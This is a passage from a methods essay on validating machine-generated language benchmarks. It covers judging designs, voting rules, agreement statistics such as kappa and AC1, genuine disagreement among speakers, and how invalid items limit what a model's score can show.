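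Approval lets researchers ask about the pair as a whole, but it also tells the judge in advance which answer is expected. For *TatBLiMP* (2026), a test of Tatar grammar, a native speaker reviewed every pair and discarded those in which the sentence meant to be ungrammatical was accidentally grammatical or the meaning had shifted. A forced choice between the two sentences could easily have missed the shifts in meaning.

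One Russian benchmark allows a rough comparison of approval with forced choice. *RuBLiMP* (Taktasheva, Bazhukov and colleagues, 2024) pairs real sentences with ungrammatical versions made using rules written by linguists. Twenty linguistics students saw a sample of pairs, along with the labels and the grammatical feature that was supposed to differ. They were told to reject a pair if, for example, both sentences were grammatical or more than one feature had changed. They accepted 94.35% of the pairs. In a separate forced-choice test on a sample of the same size, 144 crowd workers picked the intended sentence in 99.15% of the pairs.

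The gap was much wider for some types of pair. One type tests the case of a word that depends on a noun made from a verb (as "city" does in "the destruction of the city"). The students accepted 78.05% of these pairs, while the crowd workers chose correctly in 96%. The two groups may not have judged the same pairs, so the figures for a single type are approximate. Still, one would expect this pattern if many pairs had a recognisably worse sentence but were badly constructed in some other way.

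### How the counting rule changes the rate

Researchers have to combine the judges' votes into a verdict on each item, and the rule they use affects the validation rate. Suppose each of three judges picks the intended sentence with probability 0.9, independently of the others. An item then passes under a majority rule with probability 0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.972, and under a unanimity rule with probability 0.9³ = 0.729.

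| Chance that one judge picks the intended sentence | Accepted by at least two of three | Accepted by all three |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50.0% | 12.5% |
| 70% | 78.4% | 34.3% |
| 90% | 97.2% | 72.9% |
| 95% | 99.3% | 85.7% |

Adding judges pushes the two rules further apart. With five judges at 90%, a majority accepts 99.1% of items and all five accept 59.0%.

Oba and Sugawara built the CxMP test from templates that GPT-5 filled in. Its 168 judges each saw an average of 16 of the 896 items. The validation rate of 96.65% is the share of items on which at least two of three judges chose the intended answer. All three chose it on only 83.59% of items, so about one item in six drew at least one dissenting vote, which the validation rate alone doesn't show.

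Together, the two figures imply that judges chose the intended answer about 93% of the time on average. If that chance had been the same for every item, a majority would have accepted 98.6% of the items and all three judges would have accepted 80.4%. In fact, a majority accepted fewer items than that and all three judges accepted more, so the dissenting votes were more concentrated on particular items than random slips would have been.

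The original *BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019) shows the same thing with more judges. Twenty crowd workers made a forced choice on each of 335 template-made pairs. Individual answers matched the label 88.6% of the time, and the majority matched it for 96.4% of the pairs. If 20 independent judges were each right 88.6% of the time on every pair, the majority would almost never be wrong, so chance is unlikely to explain the dozen or so pairs where the majority didn't match the label. Most likely, many readers didn't share the linguists' view of those pairs.

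For FreqBLiMP, a benchmark from September 2026, three speakers judged 720 pairs, and at least two of them supported the label for 82.4%. That rate is 14 points lower than for CxMP. Both benchmarks used the same two-out-of-three rule, so the rule can't explain the difference, but the items, the speakers or the exact question might.

Researchers can give more weight to the answers of more reliable judges. Taktasheva and colleagues did this with the Dawid–Skene method, which estimates each judge's reliability from the pattern of everyone's answers. This makes sense when some judges are careless, but it is less appropriate when a minority hears a sentence differently for a good reason, because the method will tend to treat them as unreliable.

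The simplest remedy is to publish each item's *support*, the share of judges who chose its intended label. Readers can then apply their own rule for accepting items.

### Pairs with no contrast

In a forced-choice test, judges have to pick a sentence even when the two don't differ in the intended property. Suppose a generator writes "The door is locked" and "The door is shut and locked" and labels the second one uncertain. Most judges will find no difference in certainty. If they pick at random, each has a 50% chance of choosing the sentence labeled uncertain, and so does a majority vote of three judges.

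This makes a high validation rate weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose that a share x of the pairs are empty, meaning they have no real contrast, and that people guess at random on these. If half of the empty pairs pass, along with every other pair, the validation rate will be about 1 − x/2. A rate of 96.65% is therefore compatible with x = 6.7%, which for CxMP would be about 60 of the 896 items. Thirty would have failed, and thirty would still be in the test because a majority chose the intended answer by chance. At 82.4%, the rate for FreqBLiMP, the same calculation gives about 35%. These figures are the shares of empty pairs that the results can't rule out. They aren't estimates of the actual shares, since pairs can fail for other reasons.

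Requiring all three votes would let only one empty pair in eight pass, but it would also discard many good pairs on which one judge slipped. Adding judges helps only if researchers record the share of votes for the intended sentence, not just which sentence won. An odd number of people guessing at random would still produce a majority for the intended sentence half the time. With 50 judges, as in Popa and colleagues' experiments, the intended sentence in an empty pair would usually get between 36% and 64% of the votes, well below the 96% it gets in a typical good pair.

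Judges who see no real contrast may all rely on the same clue, which is worse than guessing at random. For example, in "The door may be locked after nine o'clock", "may" gives permission. If judges compare this with "The door is locked after nine o'clock" and are asked which speaker sounds less sure, nearly all will choose the sentence with "may", because it is the only word that suggests doubt, and the pair would pass with a wrong label.

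The order of the sentences may also affect judgments, since a tired judge may keep choosing the first one. Taktasheva and colleagues shuffled the sentences for this reason, and Popa and colleagues put the intended sentence first in half of the trials.

### Letting judges say "I can't decide"

A "no difference" option lets judges report empty pairs. Suppose half the judges who see an empty pair choose this option and the rest guess. Each judge then has a 25% chance of choosing the intended sentence, and the chance that at least two of three do so falls from 50% to about 16%. If every judge chooses "no difference" for empty pairs, none will pass.

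Two papers on other kinds of judgement support offering it. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) deals with moral choices, such as which of two patients should receive a kidney. People making such choices sometimes hesitate, contradict themselves or have little confidence in their answers, but a forced comparison records these answers as if they were as firm as any other.

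*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) proves that forcing people to give one answer loses information whenever they consider several answers defensible, even if nobody makes a mistake. For example, suppose 60% of judges call "The door should be locked" uncertain and 40% call it certain. The judges might firmly disagree, or they might all think both answers are reasonable, with 60% happening to pick "uncertain". The votes are the same either way. Letting judges tick both answers would distinguish the two cases, because judges would tick both only in the second.

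Popa and colleagues used a version of this for the second part of their benchmark. They gave Claude Opus 5.5 a few examples and used it to help produce 6,000 more pairs. Two or three people judged whether the target sentence in each pair was correct, both sentences were, or neither was. Anyone who answered "both" also had to mark the sentence they preferred. This combination works well because it records when a pair lacks a clear contrast and still records which sentence the person preferred.

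Popa and colleagues kept 5,942 of the model's pairs (99%), those on which the judges agreed perfectly, and removed the other 58. This percentage can't be directly compared with the 96% for the linguists' pairs, because the 99% is a share of pairs and the 96% is the average share of individual votes. The two figures therefore don't show that the model's pairs were better. The 99% may also be a little high. Popa and colleagues report that two people judging the same pair agreed on whether to accept it in 97.4% of cases, which implies more than 58 disputed pairs.

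If judges can abstain, some will do so to avoid thinking. Researchers also have to decide in advance how to count abstentions. If they drop them and calculate the rate from the remaining votes, the result is close to a forced choice. Counting an abstention as a vote against the pair is safer.

### Do people drift towards a label they can see?

In an approval design, the judge knows what the generator intended before deciding. Recent experiments on people working with AI suggestions give good reason to think this matters, although they used medical images (real or invented) rather than sentences.

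In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* (Vicente and Matute, 2026), volunteers diagnosed an invented disease from pictures of cells. The rule was simple enough for people to apply well without help. In one version, a sample was positive if it had more dark cells than light ones. An AI system offered suggestions that were systematically wrong for some samples. In the first experiment, with 175 students, those told that the system was wrong 20% of the time followed its bad suggestions less than those told that it was right 80% of the time. In the third experiment, a warning about AI errors helped somewhat, but people who saw suggestions still made more errors than a group who worked without them.

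The task was easy enough for these volunteers to see the right answer themselves, so native speakers may also be swayed by a wrong label on a simple sentence. Some participants repeated the system's mistakes even when they later worked without its suggestions. A judge who has approved a hundred labelled pairs may therefore still be influenced by those labels in a later blind check.

Expertise seems to reduce the drift, but not reliably. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct readings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

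*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* had a more encouraging result for experts. When the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers' ratings of "unremarkable" fell from 63.3% to 23.3%, while those of very experienced readers stayed at 63.3%. However, the study had only nine readers.

People who answer first can still change their minds after seeing an AI's feedback. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, participants interpreted X-ray images, saw the AI's feedback, and could then revise their answers. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong (9.6 points among students).

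That could be a good trade for a doctor if the AI is usually right, but not for someone validating a test. The check is meant to find out how often the generator is right, so the judges' answers must not depend on it. Suppose 100 of 1,000 pairs have wrong labels. Judges who can't see the labels might reject 90 of those and accept everything else, for a validation rate of 91%. If seeing the labels makes them reject only 50, the rate rises to 95%, although the sentences are the same.

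Researchers can get most of the benefits of both designs by asking the judge two questions in order. The judge first answers without seeing the intended label, and the researchers use that answer to calculate the validation rate. The judge then sees the label and says whether the pair has any other problem.

### Choosing and checking the judges

Whether experts or ordinary speakers make better judges depends on the property being checked. If the property is how a sentence sounds to people, ordinary speakers are the standard, and experts are useful only as far as they agree with them. The two groups mostly agree on textbook grammar. Schütze and Sprouse describe a study in which 440 untrained people judged 469 examples from a syntax textbook, and at most 2% of the textbook's judgements failed to replicate.

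Experts are more useful for questions that require training, such as whether a pair of sentences isolates one grammatical feature. Taktasheva and colleagues, for example, had linguistics students assess the construction of the pairs and crowd workers choose between sentences.

Experts also tend to agree with one another more, but not on everything. *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (2026) compares three experts with five crowd workers who rated the same summaries. The experts were much more reliable on fluency and on whether a summary was consistent with its source, but slightly less reliable on relevance. Relevance is more a matter of opinion, and training may not make raters agree on it. *The Viability of Crowdsourcing for RAG Evaluation* (2025) studies answers that a model writes from documents it has looked up. Experts agreed more than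 crowd workers on a sample of 30 items, but neither group produced a reliable vote. Part of the problem was that the items were few and barely differed, which replacing the judges won't change.

The number of judges needed depends on how much their judgments vary. *PainterBench* (2026), a test in which people rate drawings made by language models, plans a pilot with 30 drawings to measure how strongly two people's ratings correlate and calculate how many raters would make the average dependable. For a reliability of 0.75, the number needed is 3(1 − r)/r, where r is the correlation between two raters. Five raters are enough if r is 0.39, but twelve are needed if r is 0.2. The same calculation would work for ratings of certainty. It doesn't apply directly to votes, but a pilot would still show how often people disagree.

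Using the same few people for every item is also risky, because a lenient judge is lenient throughout, and adding items doesn't average that out. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) took such habits into account and found that the best number of raters per item rose from 9 to 20 for one dataset of toxicity ratings, and from 40 to 100 for another dataset. Ratings from three judges who each read all 720 pairs are therefore weaker evidence than ratings from three judges per pair drawn from a pool of 168, all else being equal.

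Trap items, whose answers the researchers already know, help identify judges who aren't doing the task properly. Warstadt and colleagues included an attention check in each batch, plus a hidden form field that a person wouldn't see but a bot might fill in. Taktasheva and colleagues made their traps resemble the errors they were looking for. One pair in five on the students' pages was a trap, and some broke two grammatical rules at once or changed several parts of the sentence.

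The students averaged a little over 75% on these traps, and the crowd workers averaged over 90% on theirs. The students' task was harder, but their score suggests that even trained judges overlook a fair number of badly built pairs, so the 94.35% they accepted may include some. Traps with wrong labels are especially important in approval designs, because without them a judge who clicks "yes" every time would look perfect.

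Crowd workers might also paste the items into a chatbot, so a model would do the checking without the researchers' knowledge. People disagree about how often this happens. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that warnings about AI contamination of online surveys are overstated, and Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* covers a study that found no such infiltration yet. Both research teams included employees of Prolific, a company that recruits survey participants.

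### One rate for each phenomenon, and one more question

An overall rate can hide a failure in one part of the test. In CxMP, the rate for the conative ("She kicked at the ball") was 67.86%, but this lowered the overall rate by only two points, from the 98.6% it would have been without the conative. By the calculation above, as many as 64% of the conative items could have no real contrast.

In other grammar tests too, people agree with the labels less often on some phenomena. In the hand-written part of BLiMP-RO, people chose the intended sentence 96% of the time overall, but 81.4% of the time for a rule that marks a verb's object according to whether it is a person, an animal or a thing. In BLiMP, individual agreement ranged from 97.5% for pairs like "Many girls insulted themselves" and "Many girls insulted herself" to 83.9% for a group of constructions that includes "There was bound to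 be a fish escaping". Lower agreement doesn't necessarily mean that the labels are wrong, since speakers may really differ. A model whose choice differs from the label on such a pair may therefore match many native speakers. Rates for each phenomenon are also less precise than overall rates because they are based on fewer items.

Even when judges choose correctly at a good rate for every phenomenon, the sentences in a pair may differ in more than the intended way. Judges making a forced choice can't report these extra differences, so researchers have to ask about them. Taktasheva and colleagues examined Russian pairs from CLAMS, an older benchmark made from templates and translation, and found that 15% didn't isolate one grammatical feature and 20% made no sense as descriptions of the world. A judge who only had to pick the grammatical sentence could have answered correctly on many of these.

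## What do agreement statistics add to a validation rate?

A validation rate measures how often judges accept the intended labels, while agreement statistics measure how far the judges agree with one another. Suppose two people each decide whether to accept the labels on 200 sentence pairs. If both reject the same 100 pairs, they agree perfectly, though the validation rate is only 50%. If each rejects ten pairs, with no overlap, each has accepted 95% of the labels, but they haven't agreed on a single bad pair.

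Researchers measure agreement to find out whether other judges with the same instructions would probably reach the same verdicts.

### Correcting for chance

The simplest agreement statistic is percent agreement, the share of items on which two judges give the same answer. Artstein and Poesio (2008) explain in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* why percent agreement is hard to compare across studies. Two people who choose at random agree half the time if there are two possible answers, but only a third of the time if there are three. Chance agreement also rises when one answer is much more common than the others.

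Cohen's kappa, from 1960, corrects for this when two judges label the same items:

κ = (A − E) / (1 − E)

A is the observed agreement and E is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 if the judges always agree, 0 if they agree as often as expected by chance, and negative if they agree less often. To calculate E, researchers assume that each judge gives each answer as often as they actually did, but regardless of the item. In one of Artstein and Poesio's examples, two people sort 100 utterances into statements and requests for information, and agree on 70. One person labels 30% of the utterances as statements and the other labels 40% as statements, so E is 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.54, and kappa is 0.35.

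Fleiss's kappa measures agreement among more than two judges when every item has the same number of votes. Agreement on an item is the share of pairs of judges who gave the same answer. If two of three judges accept a label, only one of the three pairs agrees, so the agreement is 1/3. The observed agreement, A, is the average of these shares over all items. For accept-or-reject decisions, the agreement expected by chance, E, is p² + (1 − p)², where p is the share of all votes that are accepts.

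This formula pools the judges' ratings, while Cohen's uses each judge's own rate. Artstein and Poesio recommend pooling when the aim is to learn whether other judges would give the same answers. The choice usually makes little difference. In the example with 100 utterances, pooling lowers the result from 0.348 to 0.341.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − D / Dₑ

D is the average distance between two judgements of the same item, and Dₑ is the average distance between two judgements drawn from the whole set. If any two different answers count as equally far apart, alpha is nearly identical to Fleiss's kappa. Alpha has the advantage that it still works when some items have fewer votes than others, and it can treat some disagreements as worse. For ratings of certainty from 1 to 7, the usual distance is the squared difference, so a disagreement between 1 and 7 counts 36 times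 as much as one between 6 and 7. The drawback is that a different choice of distance gives a different alpha for the same ratings.

Gwet proposed AC1 in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement* (2008) for data in which nearly every item gets the same answer. AC1 uses the same formula as kappa but calculates E, the agreement expected by chance, differently. With two possible answers, E is 2p(1 − p), where p is the proportion of all ratings that give one of those answers.

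### When judges accept nearly everything

Generated items often produce this kind of data, because judges accept most of them. Suppose two judges each accept 190 of 200 pairs, and their verdicts match on 184:

| | Second judge accepts | Second judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| First judge accepts | 182 | 8 |
| First judge rejects | 8 | 2 |

Percent agreement is 92%. By chance, both judges would accept 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% of the pairs and reject 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%, so E is 0.905. Kappa is therefore (0.92 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.16. Fleiss's kappa and alpha are also about 0.16. For AC1, E is 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.095, so AC1 is (0.92 − 0.095) / (1 − 0.095), or about 0.91.

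The two results differ because the statistics define chance agreement differently. Kappa compares the judges with people who accept 95% of pairs at random. Such people would agree about 90% of the time, so 92% is barely better. Gwet assumes that a judge either knows the right answer or guesses, with accept and reject equally likely. Frequent guessing would pull the acceptance rate towards 50%, so a rate of 95% suggests that the judges rarely guessed. Gwet approximates the share of items on which at least one judge guesses as 4p(1 − p), or 19% here. The judges would agree by chance on half of those, which gives a chance agreement of 0.095.

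The coin is a doubtful assumption for a validation check. A judge who is bored or unsure will probably click "accept", since nearly every other pair has been fine. Two judges who accepted all 200 pairs without reading them would get an AC1 of 1. (Kappa would have no value, because E would also be 1 and the formula would divide by zero.)

*Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa* (Vach and Gerke, 2023) shows that AC1 can be close to 1 even when two judges' answers are unrelated. The next table shows how little AC1 depends on whether the judges reject the same pairs. Each judge still rejects ten of the 200 pairs, and only the number rejected by both changes.

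| Pairs that both judges reject | Percent agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | −0.05 | 0.89 |
| 2 | 92% | 0.16 | 0.91 |
| 5 | 95% | 0.47 | 0.94 |
| 10 | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Gwet uses a case like the top row to argue for AC1. Two raters sort 125 people by whether they have some trait. One puts two people in the rare category, and the other puts five different people there. They agree on 94.4% of the people, but the pooled version of kappa is −0.03. Gwet considers this a paradox because raters who agree so often should count as reliable, though these two never agreed that anyone belonged in the rare category.

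Artstein and Poesio defend the low value. If one answer is very common, judges can agree often without being able to tell the categories apart, so the test is whether they agree on the rare answer. Artstein and Poesio show that kappa is then roughly the share of one judge's rare answers that the other judge also gave. In the example with 200 pairs, that share is 2 out of 10, or 0.2, close to the kappa of 0.16. This is a strong argument for using kappa in a validation check, because the judges are there to find the bad items, but the result depends on very few of those items.

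A low kappa doesn't show that the judges were careless. Suppose two judges check 200 pairs, of which only 2 have wrong labels. Both judges reject those 2, and each also rejects 8 good pairs by mistake, with no overlap. Each judge is then right about 96% of the pairs. Now suppose 50 pairs have wrong labels, and each judge independently notices one in five of them and never rejects a good pair. Each judge again rejects 10 pairs, and on average they share 2. The table of counts is then the same as in the first case, so no agreement statistic calculated from it can distinguish the careful judges from those who missed 80% of the wrong labels.

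Researchers can distinguish them by reading the 18 pairs that at least one judge rejected, or by including trap items with wrong labels. Traps also help because judges otherwise reject few pairs. Artstein and Poesio report Krippendorff's rule that a sample should be large enough to produce at least five chance agreements on each answer. Two judges who each reject 5% of pairs would both reject the same pair by chance once in 400 pairs, so the rule would require 2,000 pairs. Adding some faulty pairs to a smaller sample would take much less work, though researchers would need to leave those pairs out when they calculate the validation rate.

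The same problem arises in other kinds of checking. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026), by Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, records which details papers give about the people who label their data. Hardly any papers mentioned the labellers' nation of origin, and alpha for that detail was negative. Kunilovskaya and colleagues attribute the negative value to the small number of positive cases and warn against reading it as real disagreement.

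Kappa also depends on what researchers count as an answer, which matters most for forced choice. Suppose the 200 verdicts came from judges choosing the less certain sentence, which appeared first in half of the pairs. If the researchers record whether each judge chose the intended sentence, kappa is 0.16, as before. If they record whether the judge chose the first or the second sentence, each answer makes up about half of the verdicts, E falls to 0.5, and kappa rises to 0.84. Kappa is higher in the second case because the judges can consistently tell the two sentences apart, and lower in the first because they seldom agree about which pairs are faulty. Researchers who report kappa should therefore state which kind of answer they recorded.

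CxMP's unanimous and majority rates (83.59% and 96.65%) imply a Fleiss's kappa between about 0.11 and 0.39 for whether judges chose the intended answer. The exact value depends on how often all three judges rejected that answer. If researchers instead recorded the position of the chosen answer, and the intended one came first half the time, kappa would be about 0.8.

The best solution is to publish the full table of counts, which is only four numbers for two judges. Readers can use it to calculate any of these statistics and the validation rate under different rules (91% of the pairs if both judges must accept, 99% if one is enough). They can also see that 96% of each judge's acceptances matched the other's, but only 20% of the rejections did. With three or more judges, the equivalent table shows how many items got each possible number of votes to accept.

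### "Substantial" and "almost perfect"

Papers often describe kappa values in words, using a scale that Richard Landis and Gary Koch proposed in 1977. On this scale, values up to 0.20 are "slight", up to 0.40 "fair", up to 0.60 "moderate", up to 0.80 "substantial", and above that "almost perfect". Landis and Koch needed labels for an example about diagnosing multiple sclerosis, and acknowledged that the cut-offs were arbitrary.

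Other scales use different words for the same numbers. The textbook extract *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* sets Landis and Koch's scale beside a version by Altman, in which "slight" becomes "poor" and "substantial" becomes "good". It also notes that what counts as good agreement depends on how people will use the judgements.

Krippendorff's standards are much stricter. According to Artstein and Poesio, computational linguists took from his early work the convention that values above 0.8 are good and values between 0.67 and 0.8 allow only tentative conclusions. Krippendorff later described even 0.8 as a low standard. A value of 0.65 is therefore too low even for tentative conclusions under this convention, although it counts as "substantial" on another scale. The people who coded papers for Kunilovskaya and colleagues had an average alpha of 0.585, which the study describes as commonly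 regarded as decent, but which is also below the 0.67 threshold.

Landis and Koch's labels are even less suitable for AC1. Judges who reject ten pairs each, with none in common, get an AC1 of 0.89, which is "almost perfect" on their scale. Vach and Gerke argue against applying the scale to AC1 because AC1 is usually higher than kappa, often by a lot. They leave open whether AC1 could be useful with a scale of its own.

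A single label such as "slight" also doesn't show how uncertain the estimate is. For the kappa of 0.16 from 200 pairs, the usual large-sample formula gives a 95% confidence interval from about −0.08 to 0.40, which covers "poor" (the label for negative values), "slight" and "fair". *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) recommends reporting such intervals for this reason. Testing whether agreement is better than chance is less useful, since people who understand their instructions should easily agree more often than chance.

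### Judges can agree and be wrong

High agreement shows that judges apply the same standard, but the standard may be wrong. Suppose the instructions for the door test tell judges to call a sentence uncertain if it contains "may", "might" or "could". The judges will agree that "The door may be locked after nine o'clock" is uncertain, though it gives permission. They will also agree that "The door will be locked by now" is certain, though most people would hear a guess. Every agreement statistic could be perfect, and the validation rate could be 100% if the generator followed the same rule.

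Judges can also make the same mistake without being taught it. If a sentence is easy to misread, most people may misread it in the same way, especially when they are in a hurry. James notes that tight deadlines encourage superficial judgements, which can raise agreement even when the judgements are wrong.

Agreement is also weak evidence if the judges influenced each other. Krippendorff's rules, as Artstein and Poesio summarise them, require at least three judges who work independently from written instructions fixed in advance. Researchers who discuss difficult items and then vote may well reach better verdicts, but their agreement afterwards doesn't show that other people would reach the same ones. Close colleagues may agree even without talking, because they know what the research is meant to show.

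Someone outside the project can notice a misleading instruction only by reading it. Kunilovskaya and colleagues used a language model to extract details of 2,667 labelling tasks from papers published between 2018 and 2025. They found that only 34.1% made their guidelines available and only 18.7% reported whether the judges had any training. Publishing the instructions for a validation check, along with some difficult items and the verdicts on them, would probably help readers more than another agreement statistic.

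### When speakers really disagree

Low agreement can mean that judges were careless or the instructions were unclear. It can also mean that competent speakers understand the sentence differently. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, tested this on pairs of sentences from five existing datasets. They asked 50 people to rate on a slider how likely the second sentence was to be true, given the first. After removing unreliable raters and unusable answers, they had 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each.

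If disagreement were only noise, the ratings for a pair should cluster around one value. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski set aside ten ratings for each pair and fitted two models to the rest, one with a single cluster and one that allowed several. They checked which model better predicted those ten. Most pairs had a single cluster, but in 20% of all pairs a second cluster accounted for more than a fifth of the ratings. Where the models differed, the one with several clusters usually predicted the ten ratings better. The splits were therefore mostly reproducible, as one would expect if people understood the sentences differently.

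One split was over whether "confess that" implies that the thing confessed happened. Some people conclude that it did, and others are less sure. A test of certainty could easily include such sentences, and asking more people wouldn't settle which answer is right.

To test whether people disagree because isolated sentences give too little context, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski had them judge the same contrasts as single words, in sentences and in whole paragraphs. Ratings varied more as the context grew, with an average variance of 0.34 for words, 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 for paragraphs. Fatigue from judging longer texts could explain some of the increase. But fatigue should scatter ratings rather than cluster them, and the tendency to form separate clusters was also stronger for sentences and paragraphs than for words. The experiment was exploratory, but it gives little reason to expect that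 longer contexts will eliminate items that divide annotators.

Grammatical acceptability and certainty are often matters of degree, so people who understand "The door should be locked" in the same way may still label it differently. Ratings help to distinguish such cases from differences in understanding. If most people rate the sentence 4 out of 7, they probably understand it the same way but use different cutoffs when they choose a label. If half rate it 2 and half rate it 6, they probably understand it differently.

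A third kind of disagreement arises because people don't always agree with themselves. In the experiments for *Consistency is Key* (2025), people who labelled the same text twice gave inconsistent answers around 25% of the time across four tasks. Showing some items to the same judge again, after a delay, would show how much of the disagreement comes from this. The check takes little effort, but *Consistency is Key* found that researchers in the field rarely report it.

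A few votes can't show which kind of disagreement an item has. If each of three judges has a 90% chance of choosing the intended label, 24% of good items will get exactly one vote against, so a single dissent is no reason to call an item ambiguous. If 17 of 50 judges dissent, a 10% slip rate is very unlikely to explain it. Support for single items can be unstable even with more than three judges. On BLiMP and its Quebec French counterpart, QFrBLiMP, an item's support among one half of the judges poorly predicted its support among the other half.

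### What to do with divided items

The simplest option is to drop items that the judges disagree on. This makes sense if the test is meant to have definite right answers, as in much of grammar, but it can change what the test covers. If researchers drop every sentence whose certainty people dispute, they will keep the contrast between "is" and "may be" but lose most uses of "should" and "confess that", which are harder and perhaps more interesting. The test will then measure only whether a model recognises clear cases of certainty.

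Researchers can also keep the divided items and treat the distribution of human answers as the correct answer, as Pavlick and Kwiatkowski recommend for inference. If 60% of people call a sentence uncertain, the ideal model would give that answer a probability of 60%. They suggest measures such as cross-entropy, which penalises a model for giving low probability to answers that people chose. In this example, a model that gives 60% scores 0.67 and one that gives 99% scores 1.85, where lower is better.

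A model's probabilities may not match the shares of people who choose each answer unless it is trained to match them. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski found that BERT, a leading model at the time, sometimes put nearly all its probability on one answer when people disagreed about a sentence pair, and sometimes spread it over several answers when people agreed. Newer models may do better.

The main obstacle is the cost of hiring enough judges. With three judges, the share choosing "uncertain" can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. Even with 40 judges, a true share of 60% will typically appear as anything from 45% to 75%. At the 15 cents per judgement that Kaushik and colleagues paid, 40 judgements on each of 1,000 pairs would cost $6,000, while a model can write the test for a few dollars.

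For most generated tests, it is probably best to keep the divided items but report them separately. For example, researchers could give the model's accuracy on items with at least 90% support, then describe how it answers the rest without calling either answer a mistake. Suppose a model matches the label on 882 of 900 clear pairs and 60 of 100 divided ones. Its overall score is 94.2%, but 40 of its 58 apparent errors are on pairs where people disagree. On the clear pairs it scores 98%. Researchers should choose the cut-off before they see any model's answers, so that they can't pick one that gives the result they want.

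## What can a score show at a given validation rate?

Most generated tests still contain some invalid items when models take them. A model's score then combines its answers to valid and invalid items. Nobody knows exactly which items are invalid, but their share limits how misleading the score can be. Although researchers can only estimate that share, the limits are easiest to see if the estimate is treated as exact.

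### The range for one model

Suppose the door test has 1,000 pairs, 920 of them valid, and a model gives the labelled answer on 900, for a score of 90%. Its accuracy on the valid pairs could be anywhere from 89.1% (820 of 920), if it matched the label on all 80 invalid pairs, to 97.8% (900 of 920), if it matched none of those labels.

In general, let v be the share of valid items, e = 1 − v the share of invalid ones, and s the observed score. Then:

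(s − e) / v ≤ accuracy on the valid items ≤ s / v

If the lower limit comes out below 0 or the upper one above 1, it stops there.

Horowitz and Manski (1992), in *Identification and Robustness in the Presence of Errors in Data*, proved a general form of this result for economic data such as household incomes. They also showed that the range can't be narrowed without more information about the errors. The proof requires only an upper limit on the share of errors, so a researcher who is confident that at most 8% of the pairs are bad can use 8%. They argue that when errors leave a figure undetermined, reporting the range is more natural than reporting a single best guess. In machine learning, Lam and Stork (2003), in *Evaluating Classifiers by Means of Test Data with Noisy Labels*, derived upper and lower bounds when the labeller's mistakes are related to the classifier's.

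The range would be different if someone repaired the 80 bad labels. The repaired pairs would then count too, and the model could have answered anywhere from none to all of them correctly. Its score would be between s − e and s + e, or 82% to 98%.

When a model scores high, bad labels can make its score much lower than its accuracy on the valid items, but only slightly higher. The lower limit of the range for the valid items is e(1 − s)/v below the score, or 0.9 points in the example, and the upper limit is es/v above it, or 7.8 points.

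The range can be much wider for one part of a test than for the whole. In CxMP, judges accepted only 67.86% of the items on the conative ("She kicked at the ball"). If the rejected items are the invalid ones, a model that scores 70% on the conative could have got anywhere from 56% to 100% of the valid items right. This range is too wide to show whether larger models understand the conative better than smaller ones.

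Item quality also varies a lot between the parts of other tests. *MMGist* (2026), a benchmark of questions about images, draws on 18 older benchmarks and kept 7,262 of their 23,250 items after three stages of filtering. It kept 96.0% of the items from ZeroBench and 15.7% of those from MMMU. These percentages show how little an average over all 18 sources would reveal about any one of them, but they aren't validation rates, because the filters didn't look only for wrong labels.

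### What a perfect model would score

A model that is always right won't score 100% on a test with bad labels, and its expected score is the test's ceiling. If the labels on the 80 bad pairs are reversed, the model will score v, or 92%. If those pairs have no answer because their sentences are equally certain, the model has to guess. It will match about half of those labels and score about v + e/2, or 96%.

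An imperfect model can score above the ceiling. A model that gets only 92% of the valid pairs right but agrees with every reversed label will score 92.6%, slightly more than the perfect model. A score well above the ceiling therefore suggests that the model shares the labeller's mistakes, which is a particular worry when the model under test resembles the generator. Luck is an unlikely explanation if the test is large enough. With 80 unanswerable pairs, a perfect model would reach 98% only if its guesses matched the labels on 60 of them, which would almost never happen.

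*TamilEOT* (2026), a dataset for detecting when a speaker on the telephone has finished a turn, includes a ceiling of this kind. A human check found 99.3% of the labels correct where the two label sources agreed, which was 62.3% of the test, and 93.5% correct where they disagreed. The weighted average is 97.1%, and the paper warns that a model scoring much above this would be agreeing with the labeller's errors. The best model scored 86.13%, so wrong labels can't account for most of its failures. The ceiling is approximate because it comes from one person's check of 197 clips.

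Leaked answers can also push a model above the ceiling. SWE-bench Verified has 500 software problems, and a program tests each model's fix. For *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI had engineers examine 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them (about 82). Some tests, for example, required a function name that the problem description never mentioned.

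GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one case the tests required an option called "edit_only", which the problem description didn't specify. In its written reasoning, the model recalled the option from the software's release notes. OpenAI took such successes as a sign that the model's training data included material from the test.

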